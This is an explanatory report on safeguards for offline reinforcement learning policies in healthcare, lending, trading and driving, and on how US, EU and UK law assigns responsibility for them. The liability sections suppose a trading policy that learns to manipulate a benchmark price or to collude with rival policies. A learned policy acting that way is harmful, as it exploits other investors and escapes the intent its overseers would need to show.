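Random treatment has the highest value in this table for both diseases, but each of those estimates is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients' data. The estimates for the common treatments are much better supported. In arthritis, the gain over the doctors was 1.8 points on a disease activity scale where a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. In sepsis, the gain corresponds to only about 1.3 percentage points of survival, and the estimates varied enough between data splits that the true gain could be zero.

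The majority's choice might do better because it removes arbitrary differences between doctors. But patients who get an unusual treatment may be unusual in ways the record doesn't show, and leaving them out could make the policy look better than it is. Matsson and colleagues assume the record contains every relevant factor but acknowledge that it may not. The method also preserves any bad habit that most doctors share.

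Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) restricts the policy only where data are thin. As *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the developer sets a minimum count for each combination of state and action. If the minimum is 50 and doctors gave a drug only 12 times in some state, the new policy must give it there exactly as often as they did. The aim is a guarantee of the form

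$$\Pr\left(V^{\text{new}} \ge V^{\text{old}} - \zeta\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $V$ is a policy's value, $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure, and $\zeta$ what *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls the admissible performance loss. Despite the method's name, a policy can meet this guarantee and still be worse than current practice by up to $\zeta$.

A policy whose actions are limited can still gradually steer patients into unfamiliar states. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan and Shen, 2025) therefore restricts the states as well, and adds a separate constraint based on medical knowledge. The paper reports a 78 percent reduction in estimated sepsis mortality. A real effect of that size would be extraordinary, so without a trial the figure is stronger evidence that these policies are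 hard to evaluate than that the safeguard works.

### Hard limits on dangerous actions

A penalty in the reward discourages an action without forbidding it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards for the AI Clinician, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The researchers then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazard. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors made a hazardous choice 21,489 times. The original policy recommended one 20,079 times and the retrained policy 18,929 times, a reduction of only about 6 percent.

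A hard limit removes forbidden actions from the available options before the policy chooses. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study, reports that 6 percent of its policy's choices violated clinical guidelines and that such a limit caught all of them.

Deciding what to forbid is difficult. One of the four hazards was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, yet doctors did this in 54 percent of such cases. Some of these decisions were probably mistakes, but Festor and colleagues found that the patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so doctors may have had good reason to wait. A limit on this choice would contradict doctors about half the time, so it needs more investigation before anyone enforces it. The maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure is a better candidate for a limit, since doctors chose it in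 only 2.5 percent of cases.

### Letting the policy abstain

A policy can also abstain and leave the decision to a person. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that abstains where good policies disagree. The method uses half of the records to find the best-scoring policy and every other policy whose score is too close to tell apart from it. It then pairs the best-scoring policy with each of the others to build a policy that abstains wherever the two disagree, and uses the other half of the records to choose among these abstaining policies.

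The theory assigns abstaining a reward equal to the average result of the two possible treatments plus a small bonus. The shortfall from the best available policy then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 times as many records, it falls about 100-fold instead of 10-fold. The bonus reflects the assumption that the person who takes over does better than a coin toss, and without it the faster rate disappears. The theory covers only single decisions with no hidden confounding. If sicker patients got one treatment for unrecorded reasons, all the near-best policies could choose the same wrong treatment and none would abstain.

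Abstention also reduces the number of patients who can benefit. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025), a conservative rule withheld recommendations from a further 139 of 481 patients, or 29 percent. These are likely to include the patients for whom doctors most want advice. Policies that abstain will probably withhold recommendations more often from people in groups with few records, so developers should report abstention rates by group.

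### Stress tests and the six-step checklist

A stress test repeats an analysis with a different reward, time step or group of patients to see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, the vasopressin rule lost its statistical significance with two-hour time steps. Developers should choose these tests in advance, because they may be tempted to report only the tests that a policy passes.

Adjusting for the number of analyses can miss a misleading result. The stroke study tried 14 rewards, so a standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036. Its misleading gain had a p-value of 0.0002 and would still have passed.

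Tests for look-ahead bias need accurate timestamps. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) recommends storing three for each event: when it happened, when staff could first see the result, and when somebody recorded it. If a nurse takes blood at 6:00 and the laboratory reports at 7:10, a policy deciding at 6:30 must not use the result. The paper also suggests deliberately giving one version of a model future information, to measure how much a leak would improve its score.

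The stroke study's checklist puts several tests in order:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), and don't rely on the value estimate from training alone if it is at least twice as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10 percent of the sample.
3. Calculate an E-value for hidden confounding, but treat a high one as necessary, not sufficient.
4. Remove the part of the reward that patients' initial condition predicts, and see whether the gain survives.
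5. Check the result with causal methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
6. Test whether the result is stable across subgroups, and treat any differences as ideas for a trial.

The steps catch different problems. The stroke policy's misleading gain passed step 3 easily but failed step 4. Step 2 also helps in interpreting Matsson and colleagues' results. Their policy of choosing the most common treatment has an effective sample size of 52 percent in arthritis but only 3 percent in sepsis. Allowing the three most common treatments raises the sepsis figure to 27 percent. None of their reinforcement learning policies reaches 1 percent.

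Kihun Rhee based the checklist on problems he encountered with one Korean registry, and he says it has yet to be validated elsewhere. It has no step for the timing of events, so a policy trained on four-hour blocks could pass step 1 even if its FQE estimate is far too high.

### When to replace the existing decision-maker

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) proposes switching to a new policy only when the lower 95 percent limit of its estimated value exceeds the value of current practice. The limit is the 100th lowest of 2,000 estimates, each made from a random sample of the test records, allowing repeats.

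On sepsis records, the policy passed with a weighted doubly robust estimate but failed with weighted importance sampling and with a learned model of the patients. A developer who can choose the estimator after seeing the results can therefore choose one that the policy passes. Abdelwahed and colleagues also had too few patients to use new ones for each test, so they reused the same patients over 20 rounds of training. If the rounds were independent, a policy no better than the doctors would have had a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. The rounds were closely related, so the true chance was lower, but it was probably above the intended 5 percent.

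Other methods build on the same rule. *SNPL* (2025) covers several outcomes at once and accepts a policy only if the lower limit for each required change is above zero. This could stop a policy that improves survival but causes unacceptable bleeding. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), designed for buses with flexible routes, trains the policy to maximise the lower limit itself and issues a "deploy-or-not certificate".

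All such limits account for random error but not bias. In the earlier example of 1,000 sturdy and frail patients, the lower limit for recovery without the drug would be about 38 percent, well above the true rate of 30 percent.

Testing a policy in the simulator it trained in can't supply the missing guarantee. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers held back a fifth of 379 patients on heart pumps to test how well their simulator predicted blood flow and pressure. The researchers then estimated the policy's value in the same simulator. Accurate predictions for pump settings that doctors chose don't show that the simulator is accurate for settings they avoided, where a new policy would make a difference.

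### Silent running and staged release

A silent trial, in which staff don't see the policy's advice, can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that arrives too late or a unit that has changed. It also shows how often the policy's advice differs from current practice, and specialists can review those cases. Li and colleagues found no heart-pump policy that had been tested even in a silent trial.

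Silent running can't show what would have happened if staff had followed the policy's advice, because patients still get the treatment their doctors chose. It also can't show whether staff would have followed the advice. Trading firms face a similar limit when they run a policy on live prices without placing orders, because they can't observe how its orders would have moved the market.

The next stage is to let the policy affect a few patients, a small fraction of orders or a limited set of streets. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a serious injury, the injury rate is probably below 3 percent. If none of 1,000 does, the limit is 0.3 percent. A small first stage therefore catches common failures but gives little evidence about rare ones. The evidence is more informative if the deployer assigns the policy at random. In a stepped-wedge trial, which Li and colleagues suggest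 as one option, hospitals start using a system in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

### Monitoring and rollback

Once a policy is in use, changes in its actions usually show up before changes in outcomes. Suppose a policy recommended a drug for 30 percent of patients in testing but recommends it for 45 percent of this week's 200 patients. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference, so someone should check whether the cause is a broken data feed, sicker patients or something else. If the policy's mistakes instead raise the death rate from 10 to 12 percent, the hospital needs about 1,850 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. At 200 patients a week, that takes more than nine weeks, plus the time it takes for the deaths to occur.

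Overrides, the cases in which staff reject the policy's advice, are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a falling rate may mean that the policy has improved or that staff have stopped checking its advice.

Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on it. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new order software in stages but missed one of its eight servers, where obsolete code then sent millions of orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff later removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight's system was ordinary software, but a learned policy needs the same safeguards Knight lacked: an alarm that reaches someone, a way to stop trading,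 and a rehearsed return to a working version.

A retrained policy is a new policy and needs the same tests as the old one. The data used to retrain it may also be worse. If doctors have followed the old policy for a year, recent records contain few examples of other decisions. Deployers can preserve some variety in the data by choosing at random between options that experts consider equally good.

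### Do people notice bad advice?

Developers often rely on a human to reject dangerous recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care doctors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each doctor treated six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses, saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, and said whether they would stop the system from carrying it out. The researchers had written all the advice and made a third of it unsafe.

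The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 percent for unsafe recommendations, but that figure, unlike the 29 percent, includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion.

A human check with these error rates looks worse when unsafe advice is rare. If 100 of every 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would let 17 of them through and stop about 2,870 safe ones, so roughly 97 percent of the advice they stopped would be safe.

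Explanations did not seem to help. Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often when its advice was unsafe, but paid no more attention to the explanations or the patient's chart. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop unsafe advice changed their minds after the nurse argued for the advice.

The real failure rate could well be higher, because Festor and colleagues used extreme doses, put no time pressure on the doctors, and told them that nobody had tested the system on current patients. The safe and unsafe labels were also partly a matter of opinion. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports 93 percent agreement with them when other doctors tried the cases beforehand.

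Supervising a car is harder in one respect, because the driver may have only seconds to react after a long period without problems. In an experiment Victor and colleagues reported in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one crashed, although they were looking at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road but hadn't made them expect to intervene. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over the evidence in front of you.

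The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had been looking at her phone. Uber relied on her for emergency braking, yet it had cut the operators in each car from two to one the year before. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers.

### The human and the machine together

Patients and passengers are affected by what finally happens, so the policy that matters is the combined one:

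$$\pi_{\text{team}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,q(s,a) + \left[1-\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s)\,q(s,a')\right]h(a \mid s)$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the probability that a person accepts recommendation $a$ in state $s$, and $h(a \mid s)$ is the probability that they choose $a$ after rejecting a recommendation. An off-policy estimate for $\pi$ alone assumes that the person accepts every recommendation.

Suppose a policy's unusual advice would save 10 patients in every 1,000 and its errors would kill 4, for a net gain of 6. If doctors reject 29 percent of the good advice and 83 percent of the bad, the net gain rises slightly to 6.4. If they reject 60 percent of the good advice because it is unfamiliar, and only half of the bad, the net gain falls to 2. In that case, training the staff better may help more than improving the algorithm.

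People can also change their own choice after seeing the advice. Doctors in the simulation changed their prescriptions in 46 percent of cases. Unsafe advice shifted their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. Part of this difference reflects how extreme the unsafe doses were, but the result still shows that a stop button doesn't remove all of the advice's influence. Measuring the combined effect requires a study of staff using the system.

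### Reward Reports

Safeguards are easier to maintain if developers write down what they expect the policy to do. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document with six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical design, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. The document covers how the developer chose the reward, which measures they left out, and how people can contest a decision.

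A Reward Report is meant to be updated after release. It lists the events that require an update, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold, and includes a log of changes. For a lending policy, the developer might record that the reward is profit, that staff check approval rates by group every month, and that a gap between groups above a stated size triggers a review.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote example Reward Reports for the chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. They worked with BlenderBot's designers, but no outside organisation seems to have adopted the format for its own systems. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents certification as a long-term goal and suggests that the US standards institute NIST could refer to the reports in its guidance. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*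 (2023) discusses the reports favourably as a way to track a system after release. None of this is evidence that Reward Reports prevent failures, and a report can't include a problem that its writers haven't noticed.

### Which check for which failure?

| Failure | Check | Who can run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation error | Limit the policy to common actions, or abstain where data are thin | Developer | Bad habits that most experts share, and good actions that nobody has tried |
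| Known dangerous action | Hard limit | Developer or deployer | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Hidden confounding | E-value and other causal methods, then a randomised trial | Developer, with the deployer for the trial | Before a trial, anything that staff noticed but didn't record |
| Misleading reward | Change the reward, and adjust it for initial condition | Developer | Outcomes that nobody measured |
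| Look-ahead bias | Store when each result became available, then run silently | Developer, then deployer | Harm that begins only when people act on the advice |
| Overestimated value | Require the lower limit to beat current practice | Developer | Bias shared by all the records |
| Market impact | Small live orders with strict limits | Trading firm | Effects that appear only with larger orders |
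| Distribution shift | Monitor actions and outcomes | Deployer, using the developer's test results | Rare harms, and slow ones until many people are affected |
| Unfair disparity | Compare errors, outcomes and abstentions by group | Developer and deployer | Differences in very small groups, and people who never apply |
| Staff accept bad advice | Simulations with planted errors, and a log of overrides | Deployer | Subtle errors, and attention that fades over months |
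| Purpose or design drifts | Reward Report with a log of changes | Developer and deployer | Problems that its writers overlook or leave out |

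## What does the law require of developers and deployers?

The law requires some of the safeguards that researchers recommend, but hardly any law mentions reinforcement learning. The requirements depend on whether a policy doses patients, assesses borrowers, trades shares or steers a car, and on who built it and who uses it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers more of these uses than any other law. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" and has most of the obligations. A bank that builds a lending policy for its own use is both provider and deployer. A hospital that buys a treatment policy is a deployer, but it can take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies the policy, for instance by retraining it in a way the developer had not planned for.

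The heavier duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the amended Act, contains the lists that determine which systems qualify. One list covers medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, which under EU device rules include most software that guides treatment. Another covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness. Trading algorithms are on neither list. Cars are in a separate category, and only a few articles of the Act apply to them directly. EU vehicle law is supposed to adopt equivalent requirements later.

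| Subject | Developer of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Use the system as instructed |
| Data | Examine the data for bias and gaps | Check that any inputs it controls are relevant and representative |
| Oversight | Let people override or stop the system, and help them stay alert to automation bias | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
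| Records | Keep the technical file for ten years | Keep automatic logs for at least six months |
| Serious risk | Correct, disable or recall the system | Suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities |

The duties in the deployer's column come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which also requires lenders to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. VDE, a German engineering association, points out that banks must assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. But a bank can meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes.

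The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. This duty is particularly relevant to learned policies. For example, a lender that refuses loans to a group never sees whether its members would have repaid, so its refusals distort the data its policy later learns from.

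### A later start

Lenders were originally due to comply on 2 August 2026, and makers of medical devices a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates in the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

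The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

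Systems already in use when the new dates arrive are exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit also exempts later units of the same type and model. A lender that introduces a credit policy in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change, a question that matters greatly for learned policies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

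Some critics wanted the EU to lighten the duties themselves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The duties for medical devices may still be reduced. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be dropped. Its earlier *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have gone further. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes it as moving medical devices into the same category as cars, but the July 2026 amendments kept them in their existing category.

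### When a treatment recommender is a medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has excluded decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or with general sources, such as guidelines.
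3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't address the patient directly.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A dosing policy for intensive care would almost certainly fail the fourth condition. The FDA considers that a doctor making an urgent decision has no time for such a review. Even with time, a doctor would learn little from the usual reasons for a learned policy's choices. For the invented patient, the policy chose the drug because its value was 7.49, compared with 7.10 for waiting, and no doctor could check those figures at the bedside.

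The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that recommended one specific treatment instead of a list of options normally counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps programs that apply a guideline more than it helps learned policies, which are most useful where several options are reasonable.

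A developer normally needs new FDA permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. In it, the developer describes the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. For a sepsis policy, the plan might allow retraining on each quarter's records but not the addition of a new drug. The AI Act has a similar arrangement for changes that the developer sets out in the first assessment.

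A change plan is only as good as its tests, and a retrained treatment policy can usually be tested only with off-policy estimates, which can all be wrong at once. The FDA's guidance on change plans doesn't solve this problem.

### What lenders owe the people they refuse

US bank regulators have treated errors in models as a risk in their own right since 2011. They asked banks to have independent staff challenge a model's design, compare its results with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. In April 2026 they replaced this guidance with a more flexible version, which doesn't have the force of law and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI for now. It should still cover a conventional policy for setting credit limits, but a bank might try to argue that such a policy is agentic because it acts repeatedly towards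 a goal.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender generally has 30 days to answer an application, and must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

A lender's duty to explain refusals can be hard to meet when it uses reinforcement learning. A policy may refuse someone because a loan now would lower the expected return several steps later, or may approve one of two similar applicants at random to learn from the result. The usual reasons, such as high debt or a short credit history, would then be incomplete or false. The duty also doesn't cover every decision about credit limits. A lender has to explain why it refused a customer's request for a higher limit, but if its policy raises some customers' limits without a request, it doesn't have to explain why it didn't raise the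 others'.

The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that a person subject to an automated credit decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 also let borrowers ask for a human to review an automated assessment.

US federal law on discrimination has moved in the opposite direction. Previously, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disadvantaged one group more than others without a good enough business reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this standard, known as disparate impact, in a rule finalised in April 2026 and effective in July. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, for example by choosing postcode as a stand-in for race.

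The change matters a lot for learned policies, because almost every disparity they produce is unintended. For instance, a lender that refuses applicants with thin credit files may never consider which group an applicant belongs to. Other laws still cover some of these cases. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers disparate impact, and some states have their own rules. EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination by sex and ethnic origin in access to services.

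### Testing and stopping a trading algorithm

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are the most concrete in the three sectors. An investment firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially updating it. It must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits on factors such as the number of shares it trades and the size of its positions. Staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm also needs a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Every year it must review its systems and test whether they could handle twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it.

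US trading rules apply mainly to the broker that connects a trader to the market. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires the broker to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look erroneous, and its chief executive must certify these controls every year. A hedge fund that trades through a broker depends on these controls and has no equally detailed federal duty to test its own algorithm. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, recommends that its member firms test their algorithms and have a way to switch them off. It requires the people at those firms who design trading algorithms to register.

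All these controls would help with a runaway program like Knight Capital's, but they are poorly suited to a policy that has learned to exploit other traders while staying within its limits.

### Approving cars, or recalling them later

US carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and they don't need federal approval before selling it. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well a driverless car drives. A company whose car lacks required controls can apply for an exemption. Amazon's Zoox got one in the summer of 2026. Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), a scathing blog post, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab into service in Austin without going through the exemption process.

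NHTSA wants to add the missing tests of driving ability before President Trump's term ends. Its head told Bloomberg, in an article reprinted by Claims Journal, that the standards should be objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. In June 2026 the agency also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, while keeping the same standard for how well they brake. If this change takes effect years before the driving tests do, companies will be free to sell cars without brake pedals before there is any federal test of how those cars drive.

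For now, federal regulators mostly act after a crash or the discovery of a defect. Under a 2021 standing order that NHTSA relaxed in 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes involving driverless or driver-assistance systems within five days. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and must fix the defect free of charge. A software update can be the whole remedy, so a recalled robotaxi may never need to go to a workshop. The company must describe the defect and the remedy, but it does not have to trace the fault to a reward or a training set.

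California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they put self-driving cars on public roads. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A robotaxi company also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine.

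Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in assigning responsibility. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity", and the vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. The company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies safety information. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

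### The sealed file in the Netherlands

EU countries also approve vehicles before sale, but the public may not learn the reasons for an approval. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs the driver's constant attention despite its name. RDW has since urged the rest of the EU to accept it.

Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW judged the system safe but won't say how it measured safety, on the grounds that this would reveal trade secrets. RDW says it tested the system extensively on closed tracks and public roads and did not rely on Tesla's own statistics. Emails the reporters obtained show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. European experts on vehicle law told them that RDW was withholding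 far too much.

RDW may well have tested the system thoroughly, but without its pass marks and results, another country's regulator or an independent researcher can't tell whether the tests included rare events or how often the human driver had to step in. A regulator could publish the pass marks and results without revealing how Tesla's software works. American regulators require less before a car goes on sale, but outsiders can study their crash reports and recall notices, except for whatever the company has redacted.

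### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Regulators can fine a company or withdraw a product, but an injured person usually has to seek compensation under liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, makes this easier. It explicitly treats software as a product, wherever the software runs. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

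A claimant would find it hard to prove even that much about a learned policy, so the directive shifts some of the burden to the developer. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. When judging whether a product was defective, the court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A developer that still controls the updates can't avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared only after the sale.

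The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so many existing systems stay under the 1985 rules. A developer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not lost profits or an unfairly refused loan, so it matters for hospitals and cars but is nearly irrelevant to finance. It leaves claims against a careless deployer to national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make those claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

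### Who answers for a bad dose?

Suppose a sepsis policy recommends too much vasopressor because its developer trained it on misaligned records. A doctor follows the recommendation and the patient dies.

In the US, the family would probably first sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence. The court would ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and "the software recommended it" is a weak defense if the dose was plainly unusual. If staff suspect that the device contributed to the death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

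A claim against the developer depends on how the product reached the market. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design. That protection doesn't cover devices the FDA clears because they resemble an existing product, or software that falls outside the device rules. In a claim over such software, however, the claimant may have to argue that software is a product, and American courts disagree on whether it is.

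Under the new EU directive, the family could sue the developer directly, and regulatory approval would not by itself defeat the claim. The court could order the developer to hand over its training and test records, which might show that the developer knew about the timing problem. The hospital could also be liable, for example if it ignored the instructions or gave nobody time to check doses.

### Who answers for an unlawful trading pattern?

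Suppose nobody at a firm tells its trading policy to push up a benchmark price, but the policy learns to do so because the firm holds a contract that pays more when the benchmark rises.

In the EU, the firm can be liable without proof that it meant to manipulate the market. Trades that give false signals or secure an artificial price can break the Market Abuse Regulation, whether a person or an algorithm placed them. The maximum fine that national authorities can impose on a company for this must be at least €15 million or 15 percent of its annual turnover.

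American manipulation law mostly requires intent or recklessness, which a policy can't have in the legal sense, so investigators would look for it in the staff responsible for the policy. If staff saw the policy's trading pattern and left it running because it was profitable, that may be enough to show intent or recklessness. If nobody looked, poor supervision is easier to prove than manipulation. Knight Capital's losses were an accident, but it still paid the SEC $12 million in 2013 for breaking the market access rule.

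No one may be liable when trading policies learn to collude. US and EU competition law generally treats collusion as a violation only if firms have made an agreement or coordinated in some way. If two firms' policies learn to compete less aggressively without any contact between the firms, the firms have probably not broken the law, even though other investors lose as much as they would to a cartel.

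### Who answers for a driverless crash?

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise was both the developer and the deployer, and the robotaxi had no driver who could be held responsible.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Most of the official penalties that followed concerned what Cruise had told regulators. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports that left out the dragging, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. The pedestrian settled privately. No official had to decide whether the car pulled over because of a bad reward, a perception error or a hand-written rule.

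Under a 2018 rule in Britain, the car's insurer would pay the victim first and could then try to recover the money from the developer or anyone else at fault. The victim would not have to find out which part of the software failed.

When a human is supposed to supervise an automated system, blame tends to shift to that person. After Uber's fatal test crash in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Juries can divide responsibility more evenly. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the fault for a fatal crash to a driver who had been reaching for his phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, and one-third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

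### Where should responsibility rest?

Developers choose the reward, the training data and the tests, and they are usually the only ones who can see all three. One correction by a developer can protect every hospital or car that uses the policy. If developers pay for the harm a policy causes, they have a reason to find faults before release and can spread the cost across their customers. Developers would reply that they can't control whether a hospital feeds the policy late laboratory results or uses it on patients it was never meant for. Unlimited liability might also drive out small developers and leave patients with worse care.

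One reason to make the deployer responsible is that it decides whether to use the policy, on whom, and with how many trained staff. It also sees local problems first and profits from the policy. But a small hospital has neither the data nor the expertise to detect confounding in someone else's training records, and it is reasonable for it to buy a product with official approval.

The doctor or driver has the last chance to prevent harm. A doctor may also know things that never reached the record, such as how frail a patient looks. Personal responsibility gives people a reason to pay attention, and patients can put their questions to a human being. The argument for holding the person responsible is strongest when they have time, training and real freedom to disagree. It is much weaker for a driver who has two seconds to react after an uneventful half hour. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare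 Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled.

Holding doctors liable can also make a good policy useless, by leading them to follow it only when it recommends what they would have done anyway. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that US law gives doctors an incentive to follow the usual standard of care whatever the software recommends. A doctor risks liability by following unusual advice that turns out badly, but is mostly protected when rejecting unusual advice that was good.

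Responsibility should mostly fall on whoever had control over the fault, so the developer should answer for a bad reward function and the deployer for untrained staff. But harm often has several causes, and the victim can't see any of them. Britain's insurance rule for cars handles this better than the alternatives because the victim gets paid before the companies argue over who is liable. Patients harmed by a treatment policy seldom have anything comparable, although some countries run no-fault compensation schemes for medical injuries.

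### Duties that no rule clearly imposes

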